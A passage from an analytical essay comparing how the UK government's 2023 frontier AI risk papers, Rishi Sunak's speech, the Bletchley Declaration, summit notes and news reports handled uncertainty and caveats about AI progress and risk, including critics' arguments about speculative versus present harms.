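GO-Science had cautioned that progress depended on inputs, but Sunak made those inputs part of his prediction. He said that "Every new wave will become more advanced", with better chips and more computing power. He has been right so far, but a listener in 2023 could not have known from this that anything might prevent that progress.

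Sunak acknowledged unpredictability when he said of the developers, "Even they don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of." This is vaguer than DSIT's caveat about specific new abilities, but he used it well to argue that the government should test models itself.

Rishi Sunak treated the companies' interests inconsistently. He said that they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Yet he cited the developers' own warnings to explain why leaders should take extreme risks seriously, despite GO-Science's caution about commercial incentives.

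That caution applies less clearly to warnings than to boasts. A company that calls its own product dangerous is partly speaking against its interest, which makes the warning more believable. But the company is also advertising how powerful the product is, and the warning may help it shape the rules. GO-Science had mentioned the risk that the makers of a few closed models could have too much influence over how governments regulated them. Sunak's case didn't depend entirely on the companies, though, because many academics also signed the extinction statement, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

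### The Declaration and the accounts of the summit

Two expressions of uncertainty remained in the Declaration after negotiation. The governments agreed that the abilities of frontier models were "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and that AI had a "rapid and uncertain rate of change". The second is only a weak version of the caveat about inputs, because it doesn't mention what might slow progress. The governments mentioned investment only to say that it was accelerating.

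They also agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not say how likely it was. Because "potential" fits any probability above zero, governments that disagreed strongly about the odds could all sign.

The papers probably had little to do with this wording. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, a week before the papers came out, that Sunak wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Diplomats may have seen drafts of the papers, but the government had clearly settled on the main message before it published them.

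Others then described the agreement more firmly than its text supports. The UK Government's announcement (2023) called the Declaration a "shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a trade press report, went further and reported that the countries had agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The Declaration attributes the potential for catastrophic harm to the most significant capabilities of frontier models rather than to AI in general, and it doesn't describe the catastrophe as one for humanity as a whole.

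The claim about future progress became firmer at almost every step:

| Date | Text | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | Annex A | Improvement is "almost certain", provided that developers keep the inputs they need |
| 26 October | Speech | Every new wave "will become more advanced" |
| 2 November | Chair's summary | Capabilities "will only increase" |
| 9 November | Ministerial statement | Capabilities "will only increase" |

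In the last of these, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers repeated the sentence from the Chair's summary word for word. In the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science had listed four things that could make the developers' current approach falter: a shortage of compute, a levelling-off of the scaling laws, a lack of high-quality data, and slower adoption than expected. None of them appears in the Chair's summary as a possible limit on progress.

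The roundtable notes are worded more carefully, possibly because scientists and other outside experts chaired several of the sessions. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on sudden advances. According to its notes, it is "very likely" that future systems will continue to surprise people. Angela McLean, the UK's chief scientific adviser, chaired the one on science, and its notes include the line "Epistemic modesty is crucial, we have lots of uncertainty."

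The roundtable on misuse produced the most informative sentence about weapons in any of the five texts. According to the notes, models such as GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including the design of biological or chemical weapons. The word "slightly" roughly indicates the size of the effect, which neither the press release nor the speech did. But the participants treated a small effect as established, whereas DSIT had written in the discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools.

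The notes on loss of control are more worrying. The participants repeated GO-Science's statement that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, in almost the same words as Annex A's summary. They omitted GO-Science's next sentence, that many experts saw such a threat as highly unlikely, and noted only that the question was "an active discussion among AI researchers".

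They include two other qualifications instead, that current models "do not present an existential risk" and that it was "unclear whether we could ever develop" systems that would substantially evade human control. Together these give a fair impression of the uncertainty about future systems, but they don't show how many experts thought the danger remote.

This omission matters because the participants went on to write in the notes that it might be suitable to restrict some frontier AI development or even pause it. A pause would be a far more drastic step than research, so anyone considering one would want to know what experts thought of the odds.

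The Chair's summary records a similarly demanding suggestion from some participants, that governments might sometimes presume models are dangerous until developers prove them safe. But it also says that decisions about AI safety should rest on appropriate evidence, and that all the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report chaired by Bengio. Sunak had proposed an expert panel like the IPCC. The discussion paper's main conclusion, that the risks needed more research, was therefore conveyed much better than most of its individual caveats.

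The notes for 2 November have none of the technical caveats and are mainly about opportunities, international cooperation and the risk of disinformation in elections. Both sets of notes include a statement that the UK was publishing them as chair of the summit and "not as a UK government policy document". The government was evidently willing to use such a disclaimer when reporting what other people had said.

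### How the news reported the papers and the speech

Four news reports show how much a caveat's placement matters. The first three came out just before the speech and drew mainly on the papers: the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*; *No10*, from the London business newspaper City AM; and *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023), from the Irish news site The Journal. The fourth, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), is a Press Association report that the radio station LBC published soon after the speech.

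| Report | Headline | Opening lines | Further down |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | AI could worsen cyber threats | AI could increase cyber-attacks by 2025 and help terrorists, but some experts doubt that it will develop as predicted | Existential risk has a "very low likelihood", and there is no consensus on when particular abilities could emerge |
| City AM | Number 10 can't rule out an "existential threat" | AI might be able to "wipe out the human race" | The threat is "highly unlikely", the research is not government policy, and there are several plausible scenarios |
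| The Journal | Evidence is insufficient to rule out a threat to humanity | The same claim, followed at once by "very low likelihood" | Specific new abilities can't be predicted, and AI could also help to defend against cyber-attacks |
| LBC | AI safety should be a world priority alongside pandemics and war | The risk of extinction should be a global priority | People need not lose sleep over it |

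The four headlines conveyed almost nothing about the experts' doubts. "Can't rule out" technically expresses uncertainty, but in a headline it sounds like a warning. The BBC and The Journal both mentioned doubt by the third sentence, and City AM did so in the fourth paragraph. In the LBC report, the reassurance about losing sleep comes about ten paragraphs in.

The three reports from before the speech all said that many experts, or at least the government's own, thought an existential threat very unlikely. The report from after the speech left this out. It also repeated the papers' line about insufficient evidence without the qualification that followed, and omitted Sunak's remark that some experts thought such a threat would never arise. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but journalists who had only the papers to write about plausibly read them more closely than those who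 could quote the prime minister.

This also explains how a few caveats reached the public even though they were not in the press release or the speech. City AM reported that the papers were not policy, and The Journal reported that AI might strengthen cyber defence. However, City AM's headline still attributed GO-Science's sentence to "No10", which is the confusion that the disclaimer should have prevented.

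The government's press release may have caused another mistake by describing the three papers as parts of one report that drew on sources including intelligence assessments. The Journal then reported that GO-Science's paper on existential risk was "based on sources including UK intelligence", and City AM partly credited the scenarios to "UK intelligence experts". Annex B used intelligence assessments, but GO-Science's paper did not, so readers may have thought that intelligence agencies had evidence about human extinction.

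City AM was the only one of the four to describe the scenarios. It accurately called them "plausible" but did not add that they were not predictions. It also mixed up two of them, presenting an "unemployment crisis" as part of AI Disrupts the Workforce, although GO-Science had used that phrase about AI "Wild West".

City AM then described "more positive modelling", in which people work shorter hours and have AI assistants in their daily lives. Those details come from Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, so City AM's readers would have wrongly thought that one of the scenarios was largely positive.

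In a Press Association explainer, *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, Landi (2023) misquoted GO-Science as writing that many experts saw an existential threat as "unlikely", where the original has "highly unlikely". On the probability yardstick, "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. Hardly any newspaper reader would have used the yardstick, but its terms are so similar that it depends on people copying them exactly.

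Headline writers also changed some claims in ways that seem minor. The Independent's headline *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) compares the size of the risks, but the statement Sunak had quoted was about priorities. It called for work on extinction risk "alongside other societal-scale risks", which someone could support while thinking extinction much less likely than a pandemic.

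The Daily Express put the headline of Spyro (2023), *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons*, in quotation marks, as if Sunak had said it. He had said that AI could make such weapons "easier to build", or words very close to that. The headline leaves out this comparison. People have built chemical weapons without AI for over a century, so the important question is how much AI would add.

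Press reports gave very different first impressions of the same speech. Sandle's Reuters report, *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (2023), began with weapons, fear and the possibility that AI might "escape human control". In the Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" for the Prime Minister. But Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with the message that AI risks were serious but "nothing to lose sleep over", and quoted in full Sunak's remarks on the disagreement among experts. The BBC's report, which FBC News republished as *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023), acknowledged in its third sentence that the potential for harm was disputed.

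Sunak gave journalists both frightening claims and caveats to report. He probably expected most of them to report the frightening claims, as any experienced politician would, but that doesn't make his caveats insincere.

### The argument over speculative risks

Many critics thought the government had not only left out caveats but also chosen the wrong risks to talk about. On the day of the speech, the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. They argued that the summit had sidelined the people AI was already affecting most.

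The programme supports the complaint about focus. Four of the eight roundtables on 1 November were about risks. Three covered misuse of frontier models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities and loss of control. The fourth covered crime, online safety, elections and global inequality together.

Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, told an event at the Royal Society that the emphasis on frontier risks reduced the discussion to "a small basket of speculative risks". He thought it drew attention away from transparency, reliability and accountability, which had been problems long before the latest models. Brooks had a commercial interest of his own, because Stability AI was known for releasing its models openly and new rules for frontier AI could have restricted such releases. If GO-Science's caution about industry forecasts is sound, it should apply both to companies that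 play down extreme risks and to companies that emphasise them.

Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, made the argument about incentives more directly, telling the BBC that technology companies preferred to discuss long-term risks because they had more to lose from regulation of their current products. She thought the government's position had been close to theirs over the summer. The BBC's readers therefore saw the caveat about commercial interests, which ministers had left out.

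Coldicutt also thought the papers were "moderating some of the fervour", and she saw a gap between the political and technical positions. A comparison of the texts largely supports her view, although Sunak was about as cautious about extinction as the papers were.

Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor, made a more fundamental objection in University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023). He described extrapolation as "a very inexact process" whose results were often no better than random, and doubted that much could be gained by thinking about the long term. This was too strong as a claim about AI in general, because training compute grew over the following three years at roughly the rate implied by the trends in the discussion paper. His objection applies much better to particular abilities, which nobody could forecast from those trends, and to dates decades away.

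Sunak replied to such critics that, "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", they would have extremely serious consequences if they happened. That is a good argument for modest spending. He said the government had invested £100 million in an AI safety taskforce. On the assumptions of the earlier example, in which the disaster would cost £1 trillion, that is worthwhile on average if the probability of disaster is above 1%. Some sceptics would put the probability lower. But extinction would be far worse than a loss of £1 trillion, and the taskforce's work could also help with less extreme dangers such as cyber-attacks, so the true threshold is probably below 1% too.

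Sunak's policies were consistent with this reasoning. He announced an institute to test models and said the UK would not "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He did not use the argument from severity to justify strict laws.

But it doesn't answer the critics' main point, which was that spending part of a two-day summit on a risk that might never happen leaves less time for harms that are already happening. GO-Science had made a similar point in Annex A.

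In the Chair's summary, the UK Government replied that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. This is true of government as a whole, where different teams can do different things, but less true of an agenda. The summary also says Sunak set out in his speech that action on immediate harms should go alongside the focus on the frontier. The closest he came was saying that the new institute would study all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

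The participants gave current harms more emphasis than Sunak did. According to the Chair's summary, they wanted governments to tackle these harms with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier. The fourth roundtable described the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Its notes give no likelihood for this and mention no disagreement, so people worried about present harms could leave out caveats too.

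Gina Neff, who ran a centre for technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, predicted that the summit would ignore the question of who gains economic power from AI. She was nearly right. DSIT's discussion paper has a subsection on market concentration, and participants discussed monopolies at Bletchley Park, but the Chair's summary gives the subject only part of one sentence. Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect objected that the government had left workers and unions out of the summit, and the Chair's summary does not mention trade unions.
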